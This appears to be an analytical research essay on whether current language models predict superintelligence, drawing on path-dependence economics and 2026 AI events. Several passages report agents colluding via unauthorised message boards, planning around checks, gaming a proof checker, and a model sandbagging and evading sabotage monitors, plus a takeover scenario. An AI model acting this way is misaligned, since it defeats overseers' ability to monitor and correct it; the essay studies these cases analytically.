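The shared-mechanism test is therefore hard to apply to this behaviour, because its cause, the most important fact, is unknown. METR has called for independent investigators to look into such causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR's questions include whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning. Later models may not share the cooperation if a single odd run produced it, but it will probably recur if it comes from rewarding persistence and teamwork in general, because developers want both. There is a little evidence for the general cause. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and investigators have reported similar boards in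 incidents with other companies' agents.

The details warrant some caution. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. The 1,200 agents were also a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The incident most clearly shows how a capable agent may behave when it has an impossible task, a scorer to satisfy and a way to reach other agents in the same position.

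Good results seem to have carried over less well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The older tests may have been sound for the shorter tasks that models did before, but passing them was weak evidence of how a model that could keep going for much longer would behave.

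### Reasoning that became harder to read

The finding that people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning has weakened. In mid-2025, a paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers argued that reading a model's chain of thought was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor it (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*). A little over a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

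Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol could, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Because most of these results come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, they are better evidence of its ability to do so than of its inclination.

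OpenAI's results on inclination went the other way. The company ran Astra on more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own internal work, and its checks flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they had for Sol. A model whose reasoning reveals less might be flagged less often for that reason alone. But OpenAI also saw fewer destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests, which is harder to explain that way. The company credits changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. If it is right, developers' work can change the rate of misbehaviour a good deal from one generation to the next, so a measured rate is a poor basis for predicting the behaviour of much later models, even when the underlying tendency persists.

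There are at least two possible reasons why Astra is harder to monitor. One is an architectural change called recurrent depth, which Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. Within a single forward pass, one block of the network's layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. This repetition is a kind of reasoning that leaves no text. Kahn cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power, so companies have a strong commercial reason to use the technique. In 2023, a commenter on Ruthenis's post raised the possibility that developers would replace written reasoning with less transparent recurrence.

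Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture. Kahn doesn't report those reasons, but one candidate is that more capable models are better at controlling what they write. That would be worse than the change of architecture, because a company willing to pay for more computing power can give up recurrent depth, but it won't give up capability. OpenAI's tests don't separate the effect of architecture from that of capability, although greater control over the chain of thought is roughly what the capability explanation predicts.

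The loss would matter for research as well as for safety. METR reconstructed the Hugging Face attack largely from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. If a later group of agents did something similar but wrote down less of their reasoning, investigators would have a harder time finding out why.

### Whether language models became agents

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* predicted that even much larger language models would not "grow agency" if developers kept the 2023 training setup. These events are relevant to that prediction.

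If the prediction is about what would come out of the language-model companies, it failed. The agents of July 2026 spent days pursuing a goal their instructions ruled out, planned around a check they believed was in place, and organised other agents to help. They were descendants of the models Ruthenis was writing about, and they still reasoned in text. Ruthenis had thought it extraordinary to assume that the language-model approach already had the essentials of general intelligence. The incident shows that the approach can produce long-range, cooperative and deceptive planning, which he had treated as a sign of a different kind of system, though it doesn't prove that the approach has those essentials.

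Ruthenis can argue that his condition has been met, since developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks. Another commenter on his post had said that models show more agency the more of this training developers do. This may be the change he warned about, one that made models more capable and more dangerous at the same time. OpenAI's account gives him some support, since it says that persistence lets long-running models solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Astra fits his view less well, because OpenAI found it more capable than Sol and better behaved on most measures.

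The choice between these readings depends partly on how new the reinforcement learning was. Developers were already using a form of it in 2023 to make chatbots answer the way people preferred, and Ruthenis mentions the results in his post. They later used much more of it and rewarded success at tasks. That looks more like an extension of the old method than a departure from it, which favours the view that the original line of development produced the agents. OpenAI has withheld the details needed to be sure about the research model in particular. If that model's training included some quite new stage, the case for Ruthenis's reading would be stronger.

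Ruthenis was only partly right about how things would go wrong. He imagined a schemer hidden inside a network, but the agents of 2026 wrote out much of their scheming in words. Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued against Ruthenis in 2023 that powerful agents might do their planning in readable text, was one of the three people who went to OpenAI to read what the agents wrote. The investigators can't rule out that the agents also did some planning they didn't write down, but they could explain most of what they saw without assuming any.

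Ruthenis also expected people to miss it when a small change invalidated an old safety argument. Outsiders noticed the change to Astra's architecture within days of the first press report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was accurate, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. So people did recheck the old argument, although the company went ahead with the release. The failures in OpenAI's long-running model are closer to what Ruthenis feared, because the old tests hadn't revealed the problems and staff found them only once they were using the model.

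The prediction was therefore a poor guide to where dangerous agents would come from, but the warning attached to it held up rather well. A researcher who took the warning seriously in 2023 would have had good reason to study what reinforcement learning did to the language models of the day. Experiments on those models would probably have produced useful evidence about the systems of 2026.

### From the next generation to a much larger jump

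The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is small compared with the step from Astra to a superintelligence. The toy calculation can show the effect of many small steps. Suppose a trait survives each step with probability s, and that when it doesn't, the next system still has a 50% chance of having it. After n steps, the chance of transfer q is sⁿ. If s is 0.9, seeing a trait today raises a 50% forecast about the next generation to 95%. For a system ten steps away, q is 0.35 and the forecast rises only to 67%. At twenty steps, q is 0.12 and the forecast rises only to 56%.

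A few generations of systems are too short a record to pin down s, the chance that a trait survives each step. A trait would survive five steps in a row with a 59% chance if s is 0.9 and a 95% chance if s is 0.99, so five successes are only about 1.6 times as likely under the higher value. Over twenty steps, however, the chance of transfer is 12% for the lower value and 82% for the higher. Five successes in a row are therefore compatible with today's findings being either almost useless for superintelligence or an excellent guide to it.

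The calculation also makes the record look better than it is, because it treats all steps as alike. Successive models from one company share most of their training data, much of their architecture and many of the people who build and test them. If a finding about Sol also holds for Astra, this mainly shows that the finding survives small changes. It is much weaker evidence that the finding would survive a step in which developers replace the data or the architecture, and the path to superintelligence may include several such steps. Developers also intervene between generations. If a form of misbehaviour fades because a company noticed it and trained against it, the improvement will continue only as long as the company can still notice the misbehaviour.

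A good reply to this is that researchers don't have to make the jump all at once. They can test each generation, correct what they believed about the last one, and rely only on findings from the previous generation. The shard theorist's relative optimism rested on a similar expectation, that companies and society will deal with problems as they come up and that the solutions will mostly work for the next generation too.

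For this to work, each step has to be small enough for existing tests to catch most of what is new, and developers need time to write better tests before the next one. With its long-running model, OpenAI failed to meet the first condition but largely met the second, since it stopped and rebuilt its tests. Cotra is worried about both. She feels that the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to AI taking over, starting with the company that built it. She thinks another such jump could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of setting one up within about six months. She probably overstates the speed of the change, because she compares a typical case from early 2026 with the worst known case from that summer.

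## The path-dependence argument

Testing each generation of AI can show that findings carry over, but not why. One possible reason is that developers build each generation out of the last. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, writes in a short post about slowing AI down, "The systems we build now will shape the next systems, and so forth." For example, she expects events to unfold quite differently if the first AI of roughly human ability is a brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain) than if it resembles GPT.

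Grace thinks that even someone who saw no risk of extinction might want AI development to go slowly, because its initial direction may well affect where things end up. She compares the present to a plateau from which people could climb very different hills. In her view, anyone who pushes for maximum speed is in effect asking for whichever future people find a way to reach first.

*We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses path dependence to forecast what the first superintelligence will be like. It argues that a huge number of designs are possible at any given level of intelligence, but that developers will only ever explore "a tiny corner" of them. Training the most intelligent model takes about ten times as much computation as training the tenth most intelligent, so only a few companies can afford to lead, and those just behind will borrow heavily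 from them. The post therefore predicts that the first superintelligence will be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT, and that any coherent goals it has will come from its training, whether or not its developers intended them. It concludes that people probably don't need a strategy that works for superintelligences with arbitrary goals, though aligning even this one might be too hard. If that is right, much of the generality that agent foundations aims for is unnecessary.

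In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Several kinds of superintelligence are possible, and they differ in ways that matter.
2. Which kind arises depends on the AI systems that come before it.
3. Developers' present choices affect those systems.
4. Some of the effects last until superintelligence arrives.
5. So studying current systems tells researchers what superintelligence will be like.

Grace needs only the first four steps, because she wants people to choose more carefully and doesn't claim to know what they will get. Step 3 is the easiest to accept. OpenAI limited its use of recurrent depth in Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible, and another company might have decided otherwise. Step 4 is much harder to accept, because most effects of most decisions fade.

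### How an early accident can last

The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows how an effect can persist. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The share of red balls jumps around at first, then settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If r of the n balls are red, the next draw is red with probability r/n. The expected share of red balls after that draw is

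(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

which is just the present share. The same is true of every later draw, so the present share is also the expected final share. At the start it is 1/2. One red draw raises it to 2/3, and ten in a row raise it to 11/12. But if the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, one red draw raises it only from 50% to about 50.5%. The first draw has more than thirty times as much effect.

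If the odds are fixed, early draws have less effect on the overall share of red as later draws outnumber them. Suppose the person puts each ball back and adds no others, so the chance of red is always one half. If the first ten draws are all red, the expected share of red is 50.5% over the first 1,000 draws and 50.005% over the first 100,000.

In *Path Dependence*, Scott Page (2006) warns against confusing an effect on what happens next with an effect on the long run. The discovery of gold in California affected which parts of the American West filled up first, but people would probably have moved there eventually without it. Page also uses "path dependence" more strictly than most writers, only for processes in which the order of past events matters. This excludes the Pólya urn, where drawing three reds and then a blue has the same effect as drawing a blue and then three reds. The argument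 about AI doesn't require that order matter, only that early events have a lasting effect.

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled a market with a similar feedback. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one, and each improves as more people adopt it. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each buys once.

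*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a simple numerical example with two competing technologies, A and B. People who prefer A start with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and people who prefer B start with the reverse. Every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff. At first everyone buys what they prefer, so the gap in adopters between A and B moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B get a higher payoff from A, so everyone buys A from then on.

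It takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 purchases for one side to get that far ahead. If it happens on exactly the 441st, the winner has 231 buyers and the loser 210. The contest is then over, even though the split is only about 52 to 48.

Arthur (1983) gives an earlier version of the argument in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. Everyone will end up on the same side, but which side may depend on a few drivers' reactions, or on a dog that runs into the road. Even someone who knew every driver's preferences couldn't predict it. Arthur contrasts this with technologies that get worse or more expensive as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which runs out of good sites for dams. When one of these technologies gets ahead, it becomes less attractive, so the market shares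 end up much the same whatever happened early on.

He thinks petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in the way his model describes. Petrol gained a decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers switched to petrol, and its engines got the development work that steam engines might otherwise have had. Language models have benefited from a similar process, since their success has attracted money and engineers to improve them further.

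Page argues that constraints are often a more important source of feedback than improvement with use, because resources used for one option are no longer available for another. The cost of computing power, discussed in the 2026 LessWrong post, is one such constraint. A company that uses most of its chips on a larger language model can't use them to test a very different design at the same scale.

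### What later systems inherit

Puffert credits the economist Paul David with identifying three conditions that help keep an early choice in place. The parts of a system have to fit one another, a technique becomes more useful as more people use it, and investments in it are hard to reverse. Railway gauge meets all three. George Stephenson, a British railway pioneer, took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal carts he knew near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, and none of the original equipment is still in use. Yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's gauge, because new track and wheels have to fit those already in use.

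Training data is the most obvious thing AI systems pass on to their successors. Current models write text that ends up on the web, where developers collect training data for later models. Any one model's share of that text shrinks as more accumulates, and developers can filter out some of the machine-written text. Text that a company deliberately produces with a model, such as worked solutions to problems, probably has more effect per word, and the company can keep it for years. These influences could last a long time while AI learns from text, but they would end under a paradigm in which AI learns some other way.

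Distillation is more direct. Developers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The two can have quite different architectures, so a trait could survive a change that made all the old code useless. Researchers have begun to measure which traits pass from model to model. Distillation also spreads traits between companies, since several can imitate the same leading model, which makes them less likely to explore different designs. It is less likely to carry a trait all the way to superintelligence, because a student that only imitates its teacher will struggle to surpass it. The leading company therefore needs to improve its models in some other way, and the further training may change what the student inherited.

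AI systems also help with research on their successors by writing training code, suggesting experiments and grading other models' answers. Their influence could outlast any change of paradigm, because a language model can help design an AI that has nothing in common with it. In the Hyperagents experiment, later versions inherited a written instruction, which human engineers can find and delete. A preference that affects thousands of small decisions about grading and design would be much harder to find, and it could grow if each generation graded the next by its own standards. Nobody knows how often that happens, and this form of inheritance is the least understood, but it may be the most important in the long run.

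The influence of hardware is better documented. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were very bad at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Companies tried to build special hardware, but there was no consumer market to pay for it. In the 2000s researchers found that graphics chips, developed for games and animation, handled this multiplication well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

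Hooker thinks specialised AI chips now make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. Capsule networks, which were meant to handle rotated objects in images better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips most AI researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

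This could hold a rival back for years. When Hooker wrote, a new generation of chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it made commercial sense only if people would use it for more than three years. That suggests at least five years from the start of one generation's design to the end of its useful life. Researchers can shorten the wait. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. The delay may not be permanent, since in Hooker's history neural networks lost the lottery for about three decades and then won. But if superintelligence is only a few years away, a ten-year delay is effectively permanent. The chips also don't hold back every rival. Byrnes guesses that his brain-like AGI would need only a gaming graphics card.

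Governments rarely rewrite laws quickly, so rules written for large language models could still apply to later systems they don't suit. Public expectations can change in a week, but while they last they can be self-fulfilling. Arthur notes this about competing standards, where people choose the one they expect to prevail. Similarly, investors who expect language models to lead to superintelligence fund them and leave little money for other approaches. Laws and expectations therefore affect which systems people build and allow, but they are little help in predicting what goals those systems will have.

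Later systems could inherit features of current ones through data and distillation. This kind of inheritance could tell researchers the most about how a later system will behave, but it depends on that system learning from text or from other models' outputs. Inheritance through AI research or institutions could more easily survive a new paradigm, but it is much harder to predict what later systems would inherit that way.

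### Would competition lead to the same design anyway?

One objection is that history hardly matters because competition selects the most efficient design from any starting point. Page's biased version of the Pólya urn shows how this could happen. It starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour, while drawing a brown ball on turn t adds 2ᵗ brown ones. Drawing either colour makes it more likely to come up again, but the feedback for brown is so much stronger that its share always approaches 100%. Feedback alone doesn't show that early events matter in the long run. If one way of building AI is far better than the rest, companies may all end up using it, whatever they used in 2026.

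This argument has some merit. Companies quickly copy whatever works. Full automation is probably also worth far more to businesses than AI that only assists people, enough that they would have pursued it in most versions of history. The 2026 LessWrong post describes an extreme case, in which people release agents onto the internet with instructions that work like a virus, and the agents spread and compete. After enough rounds, the survivors' character would depend mainly on what helps agents survive. Its author expects ruthless strategies to win and urges people not to build such a world.

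But competition can select only for traits that affect who wins. Two systems might cost the same and do the same work but have quite different values, and customers would have no reason to prefer one until the difference showed. So companies could converge on an architecture without converging on values. This reply is weaker the more values affect performance. For example, an AI that is willing to cheat may get better scores than one that isn't, in which case competition would select for values too.

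Competition can also select only among designs that somebody has built. If only a few companies can afford to build a frontier system, and all of them build language models, the best overall design may never compete. Convergence on the most efficient design also takes time, and the first superintelligence could arrive long before it happens. In that case, its properties would depend more on the systems it was developed from than on what competition would eventually have produced.

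### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) uses it to argue that chance events long ago can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. In Puffert's account, QWERTY's designers arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. But typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, never gained more than a small following, although David cited experiments in which it was much better.

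Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in 1990. They showed that the claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and cited other studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. Retraining typists would never recover its cost, according to the evidence they preferred. Puffert accepts much of this but notes that they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

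Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the theory. In another version of Arthur's model, technology A starts with a payoff of 10 and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each newcomer looks only at the present payoffs and picks A. After ninety adopters A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with the same number. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that B's owner could foresee this, sell B below cost until it caught on, and raise the price later. They argued that people with foresight and some way to coordinate can avoid a bad outcome whenever avoiding it is worth the cost. Puffert answers that the cases economists actually study usually involve poor foresight. Adopters and suppliers may be wrong about which technology will turn out better.

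Most of this dispute is about whether markets get stuck with something inferior. The argument about AI requires only that different starting points lead to different superintelligences, which could be equally efficient, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this harmless kind of path dependence exists.

Their criticism does count against anyone who expects language models to shut out a much better kind of AI indefinitely. Even if David was right about its history, QWERTY survived against a rival that may have been 6% better. That is very weak evidence about whether language models could survive against a rival that needed a thousandth of the computation, which is roughly what Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI. Investors would have an enormous incentive to switch. Foresight is poor here too, because nobody can know how an untried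 design will perform at scale until someone pays to test it, but a small, cheap demonstration would do a lot to persuade investors.

### Could a superintelligence erase its own history?

A superintelligence could also redesign itself, and after enough rounds it might retain nothing from its ancestors. Page discusses the Ergodic Theorem, which helps to show when this would happen. The theorem applies to a process that has a finite number of possible states, follows fixed rules for moving between them, and can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. How often each state occurs in the long run then doesn't depend on where the process started. So if an AI could eventually turn itself into any other possible AI, and the rules governing those changes stayed the same, its starting point would stop mattering.

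An AI that cares about its goals wouldn't behave like that because, as Soares and Fallenstein argued, an agent usually has a reason to preserve its preferences. Such an AI might replace every line of its software and still refuse any change that made it want something different. That would close some of the routes the theorem requires. Will MacAskill makes a related point about people in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay more about the future of civilisation than the design of AI. He suggests that zealots who could edit their own minds might make their convictions unshakeable.

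The objection is much stronger for some traits than for others. A superintelligence has no obvious reason to keep its predecessors' architecture or coding style, but it has a strong reason to keep its ultimate goals. If that is right, researchers who hope to learn about the distant future from current systems should study how training produces goals more than how transformers work.

This reply assumes that the AI has stable goals when it starts to redesign itself and is good at preserving them. Neither is certain. Current models may have something closer to a collection of habits than a set of goals, and an agent can't fully check a successor that is smarter than itself. An AI could repeatedly change its values by accident. But the theorem describes only the very long run, and Page notes that reaching it can take so long that the prediction becomes meaningless. A superintelligence might take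 irreversible actions in its first year, while it still resembles the system its developers trained.

### Shaping the outcome and predicting it

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises. If they are true, present systems affect superintelligence, but people may be unable to learn about it from present systems, because a process can depend heavily on early events and still be very hard to predict.

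Let S be some trait of superintelligence, such as a willingness to deceive people, and let x and y be two ways for developers to train their models now. The choice influences S if

P(S | developers choose x) ≠ P(S | developers choose y)

with everything else about the world at the time of the choice left as it is. Suppose the two probabilities are 40% and 60%. That is an enormous effect for one decision, and developers who don't want S should certainly choose x. But someone who knows that they chose x and predicts that S won't appear will still be wrong 40% of the time. To shape the outcome, people need to know which option makes it better. To forecast it with confidence, they need to know much more about everything else that affects it.

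The Pólya urn has the same feature. After a single red draw, the expected final share of red is 2/3, but blue still has a one in four chance of ending up with the majority. The colour of the first ball therefore strongly affects which colour wins but doesn't settle it. After ten reds in a row, the chance of a blue majority is only 1 in 2,048. The winner is then easy to forecast, but adding one more red ball has very little effect.

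This creates some tension between step 3 and the conclusion. In Arthur's market, with Puffert's numbers, each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning. When A is ten adopters ahead, its chance is about 74%. Once it is more than twenty ahead, it is certain to win, so an observer can predict the winner but no single buyer can change it. If Grace is right that people are still on a plateau and can choose between very different hills, current systems are a poor guide to which one they will climb. If the first superintelligence will be a descendant of Claude or ChatGPT, current systems are a much better guide, but people have already made a large part of the choice. Both views could be partly right, since the general method might be settled while the values it produces are still open.

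A language model's small decisions while writing code for its successor may have large effects on the successor's character. But unless researchers know which decisions lead to which character traits, they can't use those decisions to predict or steer how the successor turns out.

Convergence is an objection to the path-dependence argument, but it can also be a reason to study current systems. If competition or the nature of the task forces every capable system to have some trait, researchers can learn about that trait from current systems even if those systems have no influence on superintelligence. Dolphins descend from land mammals and didn't get their streamlined bodies from sharks. But moving fast through water favours that shape, so a biologist who knew only sharks could have predicted it. Reward hacking may also be a convergent trait.

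Influence and information can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Current systems tell us a lot about superintelligence | Current systems tell us little about it |
|---|---|---|
| **They influence it** | It descends from them and keeps traits that researchers can recognise | They affect it in ways that nobody can trace in advance |
| **They don't influence it** | Every capable system ends up with certain traits, and current ones already have them | It comes from a separate line of research and shares nothing important with them |

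The 2026 LessWrong post describes the top left of the table. Byrnes's brain-like AGI belongs mostly at the bottom right. It would move up if language models helped to invent it, and towards the left for traits such as reward hacking. Because the same superintelligence can belong in different places for different traits, there may be no single answer to how much current systems reveal about it.

To test for influence, researchers have to train similar models in different ways, put them through the same later training and see which differences remain. Observing the latest model isn't enough, because researchers can't tell from one model what would have happened if its developers had trained it differently.

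## Whether superintelligence will descend from current methods

What a superintelligence inherits from current systems will depend on how developers build it. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up today's methods, switching to a new paradigm, organising AI agents into large groups, and having AI improve AI. Developers could pursue several routes at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

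### What each route would keep

Of the possible routes to superintelligence, scaling would keep the most of current methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, the same money buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient, which gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to run more copies of each AI system running today than there are people. Even if each copy were only as clever as a human, it would be hard to deny that a population that large, working much faster than people do, was superintelligent.

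But as models scale, their training data will probably change. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Developers already supplement it with practice tasks and machine-written text, and the later stages of training have started to use at least as much computing power as pretraining. A superintelligence built this way could still be a transformer but have learned mostly from its own attempts at tasks. It would have many opportunities to learn reward hacking, and a chatbot's friendly manner could fade even without a new paradigm.

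A paradigm shift would replace the architecture or the learning procedure. It might mean networks that communicate in spikes, as biological neurons do, or systems that learn from reward from the start. Genewein and colleagues think such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast. They treat better memory, or the ability to keep learning after release, as an evolution of current methods, and think AGI will need some changes of this kind. Even after a paradigm shift, developers could reuse existing training text and tests.

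A group of agents could be superintelligent even if each member were an ordinary descendant of today's models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays a small example from Anthropic, in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model from late 2026, to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and they produced a system that starts up on a laptop.

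The members' traits would survive on this route, but the group might behave in ways nobody could predict from those traits. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and others, in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and others think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. So whether a group of the same models behaves honestly might depend on the group's rules, and tests of single agents wouldn't reveal this.

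If AI improved AI, how much of current methods would survive depends on what it changed. Genewein and colleagues describe the possibilities in terms borrowed from evolution. In "genetic" improvement, AI rewrites the code and hardware designs of its successors, which could eventually leave nothing of the old architecture. In "memetic" improvement, the design can stay fixed while each generation learns from the proofs, tools and other work of the last. AlphaZero reached superhuman chess this way, by learning from the results of its own searches. In "cooperative" improvement, agents specialise and use the resources they save to support a larger group, though Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specialising.

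### The record of steady progress

The first argument that superintelligence will descend from current methods is that these methods keep working. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one capabilities index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, reaching 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The longest gap between records in that time was about three and a half months.

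The straight line begins with a change of method, though. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Reasoning models still use transformers pretrained on text, so most people would call them an evolution of the old paradigm. But anyone extrapolating from the earlier line would have badly underestimated what came next, and the present line may also depend on developers finding something new to add.

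The index is therefore good evidence that language models haven't stalled, but weaker evidence that they can reach superintelligence. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would score, and Genewein and colleagues consider the problem of measuring general ability beyond the human level unsolved. Byrnes would also expect a steady rise before an unrelated paradigm overtakes language models.

Rapid progress in language models makes it harder for rival approaches to compete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. By the time a new approach is ready, it has to beat language models that have improved since its founders raised their money.

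### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI would find a problem, plan a response, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

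Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company intends these measurements to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor entirely by itself.

To make the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that the industry has no standard method.

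The change may also be smaller than the jump from 1% to 26% suggests. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of the work to that level. A conversation about which line of research to abandon can matter more than a hundred coding tasks, yet it may never appear in the written records.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the "clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast models improve. By June, Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code had become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest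 alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 90% and s at 10, the factor is about 5.3. Even if the 90% took no time, the factor could not exceed 10.

In early September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition differs too much from Anthropic's AL4 to allow a comparison of the two companies.

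Even if we discount these reports heavily for self-interest, they make it likely that language models will play a large part in building whatever comes next. They don't establish whether that system will itself be a language model.

### The case for a replacement

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies because they think superintelligence won't descend from current methods. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." In September 2026 the magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level AI.

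LeCun's main complaint is that the models learn to predict details that are mostly irrelevant to what will happen next. A language model predicts each word, and a video model may predict each pixel. His alternative, JEPA, turns what it observes into a more abstract summary and makes its predictions at that level. He wants to combine this with a system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion.

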